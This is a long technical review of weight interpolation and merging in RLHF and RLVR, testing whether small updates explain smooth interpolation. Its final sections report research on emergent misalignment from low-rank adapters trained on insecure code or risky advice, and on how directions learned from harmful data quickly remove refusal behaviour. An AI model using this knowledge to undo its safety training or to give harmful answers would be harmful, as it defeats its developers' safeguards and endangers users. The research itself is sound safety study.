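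Before testing DAR, He and colleagues added the two penalties to PPO and used it to train a model to give helpful answers. The average reward rose from 9.07 with standard PPO to 9.52, or 9.58 when they also kept clipping. A judge model preferred the new versions' answers to those from standard PPO in 59% and 60% of comparisons. A weaker pull toward π₀ could raise the reward by itself, but the new versions also achieved more reward at a given KL divergence. DAR then outperformed standard RLHF and online preference-learning methods in the paper's experiments.

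### Later uses of weight averaging

Google continued to use WARP after the 2024 experiments. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an RL stage based on "improved versions" of WARP, BOND and WARM (which averages the weights of reward models). Because Gemma 3 also learned from a larger teacher model and from several kinds of reward, including checks on code and maths answers, its results don't show how much WARP contributed.

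LITI also offers a compromise starting point when developers repeat RLHF with a new reward model. Restarting from the SFT model discards earlier training, while continuing from the latest policy can preserve unwanted behavior or leave too little variety in the answers for RL to make progress. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares these two options with a third, starting from a blend of the previous round's initial and final weights. The KL penalty then pulls the policy toward this blend.

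Averaging can also improve the starting point for RL. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) blends an early SFT checkpoint, which gives more varied answers, with a later one that is more often right on its first try. Starting GRPO from the blend gave higher first-try accuracy with less data than starting from either checkpoint. The blend lies between two SFT models, so its success is not evidence about the size of RL updates.

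Other methods average weights during RL. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) combines the policy with the SFT model at every optimization step. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) merges past checkpoints from an RL run and uses the result as a teacher for the current policy, much as WARP uses its moving anchor. In a test with the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the merged model was stronger and more stable than the latest policy. Averaging checkpoints of one run before LITI did not improve WARP, but the two experiments used different models, tasks and ways of merging.

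Developers also merge RL runs that learned different skills. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), training on several rewards at once had made a company's model worse at following strict instructions. The developers instead did three separate GRPO runs from one SFT checkpoint, for instruction following, function calling and general requests. They then merged the three resulting models with SLERP in two steps, after comparing this with merging all three at once.

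*Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) finds that RL-trained models keep much more of their individual performance after merging than SFT models do. The result held for GRPO, PPO and REINFORCE++, and for Llama and Mistral models with 3 to 24 billion weights. It fits the idea that small updates interfere less with one another, but RL and SFT updates also differ in direction and training data, which could also explain the result. The proportion of each update in the merge still needs tuning. In *ACLArena* (2026), which merges checkpoints from successive stages of post-training, performance varied unevenly with these proportions because skills differed in how they responded to the size of each update.

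## Whether small updates explain smooth interpolation

Reward and KL divergence often change gradually as a model's weights move along the line between a starting checkpoint and an RL-trained model. Small updates are part of the reason, but much larger updates than RL typically makes would also be small enough, and the explanation does not depend on their rank. The long training history that the two models share probably matters more than the size of the update. Even when log-probabilities change evenly along the line, some behaviour can switch suddenly.

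### The argument and its prediction

Interpolation is smooth if reward and KL divergence both change gradually and monotonically with η, with no dip between the endpoints. The argument that small updates cause this has three steps:

1. RL makes only a small update to the weights.
2. Over a small update, the log-probabilities of answers are nearly linear in η.
3. Reward and KL divergence therefore vary smoothly with η.

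The argument also makes a numerical prediction. Let s(y) be the logarithm of the trained policy's probability for answer y divided by the starting policy's. If log-probabilities are linear in η, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the interpolated policy is

π_η(y) = π₀(y) × exp(η × s(y)) / Z(η)

This is exact for a choice of a single token and approximate for longer answers, because a language model rescales its probabilities at every token. Differentiating gives

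slope of the reward = Cov(r, s)

slope of the KL divergence = η × Var(s)

where the covariance and variance use the interpolated policy's own probabilities. A variance is never negative, so KL divergence never falls as η rises. The reward rises as long as the answers that RL made more likely tend to be the better ones.

For a small change in the policy, the covariance C and variance V stay roughly constant, so

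reward gain ≈ Cη and KL ≈ ½Vη²

Setting η to 0.3 then keeps 30% of the reward gain with 9% of the KL divergence. Eliminating η gives a reward gain of C × √(2 × KL / V), so the gain grows as the square root of the KL divergence. This is why interpolating back toward the start lowers KL divergence faster than reward.

For a larger change, C and V vary along the line, even if the log-probabilities remain exactly linear. The earlier three-answer example shows the effect. Policy gradient training raised the chance of a correct answer from 30% to 98%, and interpolating the log-probabilities gives:

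| η | Reward gain kept, small-change rule | KL, small-change rule | Reward gain kept, three-answer example | KL, three-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 48% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 95% | 86% |

When log-probabilities are linear over a large change in the policy, the reward rises quickly and then levels off, while KL divergence grows slowly at first and then almost in a straight line. WARP's curves have this shape, so they fit this case better than they fit the small-change rule.

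The WARP paper also begins its own theory by assuming that the model's outputs are linear in the weights. It concludes that the KL divergence at η is at most η times the full divergence. The proof replaces the interpolated policy with a mixture of the two policies' probabilities, which amounts to flipping a biased coin to decide which model answers. The bound is correct for such a mixture, but it can fail if the log-probabilities change linearly instead. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 50% to 99.9999%. Halfway between the two in log-odds, the probability is already 99.9%, and the KL divergence is 99% of its full value.

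A coin flip between the models would also make the reward exactly linear in η, but the measured reward lies above that line. Ramé and colleagues assume this advantage based on their own curves rather than deriving it from the theory.

### Why interpolated models can beat checkpoints

Linear log-probabilities don't explain why WARP's interpolated models earn more reward than checkpoints from the training runs at the same KL divergence. In the three-answer example, interpolation gives no such advantage. The halfway blend answers correctly 81% of the time at a KL divergence of 0.61 nats, and the training run reached the same success rate at about 0.60 nats.

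Noise in the updates is one possible explanation. Suppose the total change in the weights has a useful part that grows in proportion to the number of steps and a random part that grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 30% of the steps, the useful part has reached 30% of its final length and the random part 55%. Interpolating the final model back to η = 0.3 shrinks both parts to 30%. The interpolated model and the 30% checkpoint have the same useful part, but the random part contributes 9% of its final KL divergence in the interpolated model and 30% in the checkpoint.

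This would explain why training longer and then using a smaller η improved WARP's results even at low KL. It would also explain why merging independent runs helped much more than averaging late checkpoints from a single run, since late checkpoints share most of their accumulated noise. However, no WARP experiment measured the two parts separately.

The form of the RLHF optimum is another possible explanation for smooth interpolation. With a fixed anchor and penalty β, the optimal policy multiplies each of the anchor's probabilities by exp(r/β). Interpolating log-probabilities between the anchor and the optimal policy, with weight η on the latter, changes this factor to exp(ηr/β), which gives the optimal policy for a penalty of β/η. So if a run reached its optimum and log-probabilities were exactly linear in the weights, every blend of the anchor's and the trained model's weights would earn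 the highest possible reward at its KL divergence from the anchor. A checkpoint from partway through the run need not be optimal for any penalty. WARP meets these conditions only loosely, because its anchor moves and its runs stop after a set number of steps.

Ramé and colleagues cite three other possible explanations from earlier work. Interpolation may restore general features that fine-tuning damaged, it may combine a more varied set of features, and the ideal weights may lie between the merged weights and the initial weights. These explanations are compatible with each other and with the noise explanation, and the experiments don't distinguish between them.

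### Whether the updates are small enough

The small-change rule needs the update's effect on the policy to be small, not just its length.

WARP's policies moved a long way in KL divergence. At 100 nats, a 300-token answer averages 0.33 nats per token, equivalent to turning a 50–50 choice between two tokens into an 88–12 choice at every position. The change is probably much less evenly spread, because RL with verifiable rewards leaves most token choices almost untouched. If a tenth of the tokens accounted for all the divergence, they would average 3.3 nats each, which is like raising a token's probability from 4% to near certainty. The quadratic approximation for KL can't describe such tokens because it assumes that probabilities change by a small fraction.

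Linear log-probabilities are a weaker requirement. A token's log-odds can rise steadily from −3 to +5 along the line while its probability follows an S-shaped curve. Shiromani's tests, which support the quadratic approximation, also included no long RLHF runs with a learned reward like WARP's.

### Direct tests of linearity

The most direct evidence comes from *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time, using checkpoints saved throughout RLVR runs. More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7. The typical R² was about 0.8, compared with about 0.4 in SFT on the same base model.

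They then measured the log-probability that each checkpoint gave to every token in a fixed set of reasoning traces written by the base model. These log-probabilities also changed almost linearly, with R² values again typically near 0.8. They rose steadily for words such as "wait" and "but", and fell for "alternatively". The pattern held in 13 settings, covering three RL algorithms and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights.

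An R² of 0.4 is weak evidence of a trend, since fitting a straight line to a random walk gives an average R² of about 0.44. The RL figure suggests a real drift, which is hard to reconcile with Shiromani's finding that the distance from the starting weights grew much as it would in a random walk under DPO and GRPO. However, the two sets of runs differed in model, length and learning rate.

These tests track training steps, not η. The two are equivalent only if the weights move in a straight line at constant speed, so that the checkpoint after 30% of the steps is the same as the blend at η = 0.3. Interpolation would therefore have no advantage over ordinary checkpoints if the path were perfectly straight. It might improve on them more as the path curves, but these results would then be weaker evidence about interpolation.

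Wang and colleagues also tested whether small updates cause the linearity, and concluded that they don't. Weights that changed by more than 5% still had an average R² above 0.7. The average was also above 0.7 in a run with a tenfold higher learning rate, which made training unstable and cut accuracy on AIME 2024 by about 30%. Replacing AdamW with plain SGD or starting from a base model without SFT didn't remove the linearity either.

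This rules out small updates as the main reason individual weights move in straight lines. It doesn't show that outputs would stay linear regardless of the update's size. The 5% test is also weak, because a weight of 0.0001 changes by 5% when it moves by only 0.000005.

They favor noise as the explanation. RLVR rewards a whole answer at once, so the signal for any one token is unreliable. Over many steps, rare patterns tend to cancel out, leaving a steady drift toward common, successful ones. When they tested this by adding noise to SFT, the median R² rose from 0.43 to as much as 0.58, then fell as they added more. Noise therefore contributes to linearity, but adding it did not make SFT as linear as RL.

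Small updates also matter in their theory. They prove that the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful answers at the start of training. The proof assumes that the network behaves almost linearly in its weights, and the error bound grows with the distance from the starting checkpoint.

A calculation for a single layer gives better support to the claim that small updates make outputs linear. If a layer's weights change by ηΔW and its input by ηΔx, its output is

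(W + ηΔW)(x + ηΔx) = Wx + η(ΔW x + W Δx) + η² ΔW Δx

Only the last term is nonlinear in η. If W and ΔW act on Δx in proportion to their norms, the ratio of this term to W Δx is roughly the relative size of the weight update, or about 0.1% for a typical RLVR update and 15% for Olmo 3's SFT stage. When Wang and colleagues measured the terms in a representative layer, the nonlinear one was negligible, and most of the change in the output came from small changes accumulated in earlier layers. The calculation leaves out the activation functions between layers, so it doesn't establish linearity for the whole network.

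Extrapolating from the weights at steps 0 and 300 raised accuracy on AIME 2024 until about the point predicted for step 900, three times the original update, after which accuracy fell. The paper attributes the fall to errors in the estimated direction, which grow as the update is stretched, but growing nonlinearity could produce the same pattern. Comparing extrapolated weights with equally extrapolated log-probabilities would help distinguish these explanations, because the two methods produce the same policy only if log-probabilities are linear in the weights.

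### Linear log-odds can still produce a sudden switch

Pairs of long-trained reasoning models show a gap in the argument's last step. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, blended two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, and the Thinking version writes out long reasoning first. They tested the blends on maths problems from AIME 2025 and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions:

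| Share of Thinking weights | AIME 2025 | IFEval | IFEval answers with explicit thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6 | 83.5 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 79.7 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 70.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 69.9% |
| 0.6 | 71.0 | 85.9 | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 86.9 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 100% |

The maths score rises smoothly throughout, levelling off near the end, but the IFEval score falls by almost 15 points before recovering. Wu and colleagues attribute the fall to longer answers, because some of the instructions limit length. The average IFEval answer grew from 1,174 tokens to 6,492 at a share of 0.4, then shrank to 1,445 at 0.6, once explicit thinking had become the norm.

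Almost all of the rise in explicit thinking happens between shares of 0.4 and 0.6. Over that range, the log-odds of thinking rise in a nearly straight line, from about −4.1 at 0.4 to 0.8 at 0.5 and 5.5 at 0.6. These figures pool many prompts, so they don't prove that the log-odds are linear for any one prompt, but they show that an abrupt switch is compatible with linear log-probabilities. If the log-odds of a choice change by nearly 50 over the whole line, almost all of the visible change happens on the short stretch where they are near zero.

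Interpolation can look smoother when the measure doesn't depend on a single switch. *MI-Distillation* (2026) interpolated between instruction-following and reasoning models and used embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, to compare the reasoning the blends wrote. The reasoning shifted progressively along the line, and neighbouring blends produced similar text. Wu and colleagues found the same three stages in Llama 3.1 8B and in a larger Qwen3 model, where thinking appeared later on the line.

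These experiments differ from WARP's because neither Qwen model is the other's starting checkpoint. They are closer to merging two models than to interpolating between an RL-trained model and the checkpoint it started from.

### Larger updates can also interpolate well

If interpolation worked only because RL updates are small, it should fail for longer and denser updates. Wortsman and colleagues had already shown that it works for supervised fine-tuning of image models. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) tested it on continued pretraining, where a language model keeps learning to predict text but on more specialized data.

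Researchers trained models with the OLMo 2 architecture on maths, instructions, code or ordinary text for 10 to 20 billion tokens, then interpolated between pairs of models from the same pretrained checkpoint. They plotted each blend's score on one skill against its score on another and compared the results with a straight line between the two original models. A blend above the line keeps more of both skills than averaging the scores would suggest.

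| Model size | Pretraining before the split | Maths blends compared with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 20 billion tokens | Below |
| 1 billion weights | 400 billion tokens | About level |
| 1 billion weights | 4 trillion tokens | Slightly above |
| 7 billion weights | 4 trillion tokens | Clearly above |
| 13 billion weights | 5 trillion tokens | Clearly above |

All of these pairs share a starting checkpoint, but blending worked best after long pretraining and in large models. This doesn't fully separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of update size, because a model with more pretraining may move a different distance during the next stage. Blends also did worse than models trained directly on a mixture of the data, so blending isn't necessarily the best way to combine two models' skills, even when the path between them is smooth.

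Flat directions provide a cleaner argument that updates need not be tiny. Rotating the space between an attention head's value and output matrices leaves the policy unchanged. Suppose every direction in that space rotates by an angle θ. Averaging the original and rotated matrices then multiplies the head's output by

(1 + cos θ) / 2

A rotation of 20° moves both matrices by 35% of their norm, hundreds of times as far as a typical RLVR update, but shrinks the head's output at the midpoint by only 3%. At 180°, the move is 200% of the norm and the output at the midpoint is zero. For this kind of movement, size matters much only at distances far larger than those RL covers.

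### Why rank doesn't matter

When an update Δ is scaled by a small η, the reward gain is about η times the slope of the reward along Δ, and the KL divergence is about ½η²ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Two updates with the same slope and the same ΔᵀFΔ therefore have the same predicted reward and KL curves, even if one has rank one and the other has full rank. A low-rank update can still be large, so low rank doesn't make a linear approximation more reliable.

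The *Diffract* results agree with this. Borodin and colleagues removed the weakest singular directions from each update and measured the remaining maths accuracy. In the 1-billion-weight model, removing the weakest 30% cut accuracy by about 10% in relative terms, whether the model had been pretrained on 100 billion or 4 trillion tokens. Interpolation improved with more pretraining, even though the updates became no easier to compress.

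Compressibility and good interpolation occur together in larger models. The 7-billion-weight model lost no measurable accuracy when half of its update's singular directions were removed, and the 13-billion-weight model lost none when 70% were removed. But an update that still needs 30–50% of its directions isn't low-rank in the usual sense, and model size could explain both the compressibility and the good interpolation.

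Rank could still matter indirectly. Restricting training to a low-rank update might change which solution it finds, how far the weights move or how much noise they accumulate, and each of these could affect interpolation.

### Shared training and linear mode connectivity

Linear mode connectivity offers a different explanation. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is that two models are linearly connected if no point on the straight line between them has a loss much higher than the worse endpoint. A rise above that level is called a loss barrier. This definition is weaker than smoothness, since it allows the loss to vary along the line as long as there is no barrier. On IFEval, the two Qwen3 models don't meet even this condition, because their midpoint scores well below both.

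A tiny network shows why a shared history matters. It has two hidden units, and each passes on its input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. The first unit receives x, the second receives −x, and the network outputs the first unit minus the second, which always equals x. Swapping the units gives a second network that computes the same function. Each unit's incoming and outgoing weights are 1 in one network and −1 in the other, so averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, and the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

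Networks trained separately from scratch can arrange their units in different orders, so averaging them mixes unrelated parts. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains that linear connectivity, where loss stays low along the straight line between two networks, typically requires either a shared early part of training or a reordering that lines up the units. Without either, loss is often much higher at the midpoint. Models trained from the same pretrained checkpoint begin with their units lined up, and neither RL nor ordinary fine-tuning is likely to rearrange them completely. Reordering all the rows of a matrix whose rows are independent and random would move it by about 141% of its norm, whereas Olmo 3's SFT stage moved the weights by 15–16%.

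A shared start and a small update are therefore related explanations, but they put very different limits on how far the weights can move. The update only has to be small enough that the units keep roughly the same roles. This is probably true of most SFT as well as RL, so the weights don't have to move as unusually little as they do in RL.

The best evidence from RLHF comes from Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, an earlier project by the lead author of WARP. They trained separate copies of one model on different rewards and interpolated between the results. In RL, they count models as linearly connected if every reward satisfies

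reward of the blend ≥ weighted average of the models' rewards

They started with an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Using PPO, a standard RL algorithm, and LoRA, they trained it for tasks including news summaries, Stack Exchange answers and general assistance. For summaries, one reward model focused on completeness and another on factual accuracy. The blended models scored higher than the weighted average of the endpoints' rewards. They also scored close to models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards, an approach that needs a separate training run for each weighting.

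The method also worked for image captioning, image generation, visual question answering and a simulated walking robot. Some of these experiments trained low-rank adapters, some a fraction of the weights, and some all the weights. This is further evidence that linear connectivity doesn't depend on low rank.

To test the effect of distance, Rame and colleagues doubled the length of training for summaries and captions. The blends still worked well, and the team concluded that a shared pretrained start is the only condition needed. That conclusion is too strong, because the longer training may not have moved the weights much farther. If they move like a random walk, twice as many steps take them only 1.4 times as far.

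They also found that blending worked best when the rewards were similar and less well when they conflicted. In image generation, for example, performance fell when they added a reward inversely related to image quality. They suggest that conflicting rewards may push the weights further apart, which would mean that distance matters after all.

Their theory also assumes nearby weights. Suppose that each reward falls with the squared distance from its own best point:

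R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − k_i × ‖θ − θ_i‖²

Then any positively weighted sum of the rewards has its maximum at a weighted average of the points θ_i, so interpolation can find the best compromise. Halfway between two of these points, each of the two corresponding rewards is below its maximum by only a quarter as much as it is at the other point. A quadratic is usually a good approximation over a limited region, and the theory doesn't give the size of that region for a real model.

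If a model's outputs were exactly linear in its weights, averaging the weights of several models would give the same result as averaging their outputs, which is called ensembling. In the captioning experiment, ensembling did better, which suggests that the outputs weren't exactly linear in the weights. Ensembling also doubled the computation needed to use the model.

### Curvature and model width

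Perhaps updates interpolate well because they follow directions in which the model's outputs change slowly. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared several directions at the same distances. Along random directions, benchmark scores stayed almost constant over a wide region, which they call a basin, and then collapsed. Along the worst direction an optimizer could find, a very short move destroyed every ability they tested.

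Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes, depending on the data. For Qwen2.5-7B, the direction toward its official long-context version behaved much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower safe region. Moving in the direction produced by ten training steps on harmful examples quickly removed the model's safety behaviour but left its maths and coding scores intact.

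Low curvature is a poor explanation for smooth interpolation in RL, though, because Shiromani found that RLVR updates point in unusually sensitive directions. The updates may still interpolate smoothly because they are short enough to offset that sensitivity, which is the strongest case for the small-update explanation. High curvature also doesn't imply a bumpy path, since a steep slope can be smooth.

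The result also depends on the measurement. Chen and colleagues found flat basins with sharp edges when they scored generated answers as right or wrong. When they used benchmarks based on the probabilities the model assigns to answers, the same kind of landscape was smooth. A benchmark score can therefore stay flat while the model's probabilities change steadily.

Width may also help. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) lists it alongside shared training history as a reason to expect linear connectivity, citing evidence that wide enough networks have low barriers once their units are lined up. Chen and colleagues found that basins grow with model size, and the *Diffract* blends improved from 1 billion to 7 billion weights with the same amount of pretraining. But larger models are also deeper and usually more capable, so these results don't isolate the effect of width. Width on the scale of today's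 models also can't be essential, since weight averaging already worked in GPT-2 Large and OpenLLaMA-3B.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The existing experiments usually change several possible causes at once. A better experiment would run the same RLHF recipe from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining, then compare updates of equal length and equal KL divergence. At each η, researchers would record the log-probabilities that the blended weights give to a fixed set of answers. They would compare these with the blend of the endpoints' log-probabilities, renormalized at every token. The gap would measure nonlinearity directly, without the thresholds that complicate benchmark scores.

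If small updates are the main cause of smooth interpolation, the gap should grow with the length of the update and depend little on pretraining. If shared pretraining is the main cause, the gap should shrink with more pretraining, even when the update's length stays fixed. Repeating the experiment with rank-one LoRA, higher-rank LoRA and full training, matched for reward and KL divergence, would test the role of rank. Repeating it with models of equal depth but different widths would test the role of width.

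Rotating the attention heads of a trained model would be a useful control. The rotated model gives exactly the same answers as the original but lies further from the starting checkpoint in weight space. Researchers could therefore increase this distance while holding reward, KL divergence and pretraining fixed, and find the distance at which interpolation begins to fail. If RL updates are much smaller than that, their small size can't be what distinguishes them from other updates that interpolate well.

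## Small updates that change behaviour abruptly

A very small weight update can change a model's behaviour abruptly. The clearest case is greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely next token. A negligible shift in probabilities can swap the top two tokens and change the whole answer. When the model samples its answers, an abrupt change in behaviour requires a non-negligible change in KL divergence, but a small or low-rank update can produce that if it moves the weights in a direction that strongly affects the outputs. The most striking examples come from SFT on narrow data, so they apply only partly to RLHF.

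### Near-ties between tokens

Suppose a model starts its answer with "Yes" 51% of the time and "No" 49% of the time, and an update swaps the two probabilities. The log-odds of "Yes" move from 0.04 to −0.04, and the KL divergence is

0.49 × ln(0.49/0.51) + 0.51 × ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.0008 nats

Greedy decoding always answered "Yes" before the update and always answers "No" after it. If only "Yes" leads to a correct answer, greedy accuracy on this prompt falls from 100% to 0%, while sampling accuracy falls from 51% to 49%. If the update doesn't change the probabilities of later tokens given the earlier ones, the KL divergence for whole answers is also 0.0008 nats, however different the two continuations are.

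Sampled behaviour can't jump like this while KL divergence stays near zero. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any kind of answer to a prompt to at most √(KL/2), which is two percentage points here. Greedy decoding creates the step because the greedy answer switches at a single point, η = 0.5 in this example, even if log-probabilities are linear in η.

Near-ties between the most likely tokens are common enough that rounding errors can change a model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, without changing any weights. With bf16 arithmetic, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these combinations. With float32, it hardly varied.

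A model computes a score called a logit for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) estimates that changing the number format typically moves the gap between two logits by only about 0.037 in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. The gap between "Yes" and "No" in the example is about as small, at 0.04. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), training models to widen the gap between their top two tokens reduced divergence between runs on GSM8K from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Where tokens still flipped, the median gap was 0.125, which is also the spacing between neighbouring bf16 values from 16 to 32.

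Changing an early token can change the rest of the response. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), the first few tokens often determined whether a model reasoned straight through a problem or went back to check its steps. Starting the answer with a word such as "Okay" made checking more likely and raised performance on altered arithmetic problems by up to 60%.

### Smooth averages and sudden switches

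The average refusal rate can change gradually even when the answer to each prompt switches suddenly. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding on 1,000 prompts, and each answer changes from compliance to refusal at its own value of η. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising η by 0.01 switches about ten prompts, and the refusal rate rises almost linearly. If they are all close to 0.6, the refusal rate jumps when η is near 0.6.

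Sampling softens each switch, but the change is still abrupt if the log-odds of refusal rise steeply along the line.

*How Alignment Routes* (2026) gives a real example of an average hiding such differences. One model refused only 9 of 120 politically sensitive prompts, or 7.5%, but it refused all eight about Tiananmen. The researchers then added a fixed vector to one layer's output, which has the same effect as changing the layer's bias. As they increased the vector's strength, refusals began at different strengths for different topics.

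Average KL divergence can also be small when a model's behaviour changes abruptly on a few prompts. If a model goes from refusing a prompt 99% of the time to refusing it 1% of the time, the divergence on that prompt is at least 4.5 nats. If this happens on one prompt in a thousand and nothing else changes, the average may be as low as 0.0045 nats.

### Short updates in sensitive directions

The direction of a weight update matters as much as its length. Shiromani found that a GRPO update of 0.1% of the weights' norm shifts a small Qwen model by 10–15 nats of KL divergence over a 500-token answer, while a random update of the same length shifts it by about 0.05 nats. Pinsker's inequality implies that the random update can change the probability of any behaviour by at most 16 percentage points, but it sets no limit for the GRPO update. This is consistent with the weak link that Shenfeld and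 colleagues found between weight distance and forgetting.

RL can also have a large effect when it trains very few parameters, as in the 13-parameter experiment of Morris and colleagues. With 10,000 parameters, the same model reached 95% on GSM8K. However, a large improvement can be gradual, and an update to few parameters can still move the weights a long way.

### Emergent misalignment from rank-one adapters

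Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a single rank-one LoRA adapter can cause it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt their experiment in *An Emergent Mirage*. They used SFT to train one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and kept the model's original weights frozen. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, note that rank-one adapters in a few layers also cause emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion weights.

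These updates have the lowest possible rank, but they aren't necessarily small. Standard LoRA multiplies the product of its two trained matrices by a scaling factor divided by the rank. Rao and colleagues used a factor of 256 for the rank-one adapter and 64 for a rank-32 adapter, so the multipliers were 256 and 2.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code at different ranks, then sampled 800 answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. A judge model marked 10.4% of the answers as coherent but misaligned at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Full SFT on the same data produced about 0.3%.

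They argue that this happens because a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already represents. The model's activations moved toward this persona with a rank-one adapter (cosine similarity 0.17) and away from it under full SFT (−0.10). Adding the persona direction to a related model's activations made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction.

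Low rank isn't the general cause, though. The same experiment produced no rank-one peak in the 7B and 14B models, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2%. Full SFT on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, and reproducing that effect took many of the update's singular directions. In other experiments with insecure code, described in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, a post from the research group FAR.AI, misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks. *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025), which also used insecure code, trained adapters in a single layer and found a generally stronger effect at rank 32 than at rank 4.

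Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether the size of the update mattered by penalizing the distance the weights moved during full SFT on insecure code. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength, so shrinking this update didn't create misalignment. The test can't show whether a smaller version of a misaligning update would still be harmful, because this update was nearly harmless even without the penalty.

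### How suddenly misalignment appears

Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition during training. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the adapter learns a misaligned direction within a narrow window of training steps, and the transition also appears in how misalignment responds to scaling. A follow-up by Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changes well after the gradient peaks in size. A model may therefore learn the direction before it is strong enough to change many answers.

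Rao and colleagues reproduced the misalignment but not a reliable transition. They tracked how sharply the adapter's path turned and found a spike near step 200 of the first training phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. It also didn't recur when they retrained the model on safe advice and then on risky advice again. At first, training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment permanently. But the safe answers were longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

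In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found a sharper change in DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion weights. They trained separate rank-32 adapters on secure and insecure code. In one run, the two models were about equally aligned until step 8 of 40, by which point the insecure-code model had learned 93% of the coding task. Its alignment then fell steeply. Other models that became misaligned did so later, mostly between steps 12 and 36. Only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently.

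Part of the suddenness can come from the scoring. Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. An answer whose score fell steadily from 90 to 10 wouldn't count as misaligned until three-quarters of the way through the decline. Schreiber and Goldstein instead averaged scores on a 0-to-10 scale, so a cutoff can't explain their result.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study of emergent misalignment, the rate was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026) tested 8 models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

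### Thresholds in safety and refusal

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, moved the weights of four chat models in random directions. The models kept refusing harmful requests within a region the researchers call the "safety basin", but abruptly stopped refusing outside it. Their general abilities declined more gradually. When the researchers interpolated from the pretrained Llama 2 7B to its chat version, safety also changed little near the chat version.

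The experiments explored random changes of up to half the weights' norm, hundreds of times the length of a typical RLVR update, so these steps don't show that tiny updates are dangerous in general. The measurement method also made abrupt steps more likely to appear, because it used deterministic decoding and searched for refusal phrases. It counted the pretrained model as refusing when the model only repeated safety instructions from its prompt.

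But safety can be much more fragile on particular prompts or in particular directions. Peng and colleagues found that slight random changes to the weights made many jailbreaks fail. Those prompts had been optimized against the original weights, so they probably worked by a narrow margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *AsFT* that Llama 2 stayed safe when its weights moved far along the line between its unaligned and aligned versions, but quickly lost its safety when they moved in directions learned from harmful data. Penalizing movement away from that line during fine-tuning cut the average rate of harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1%.

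Interpolating from an instruction-tuned model back toward its pretrained model can remove the safety gain before reaching the pretrained weights. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), the blended models became less safe on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, as they moved toward the pretrained model, then levelled off near its score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed across the blends.

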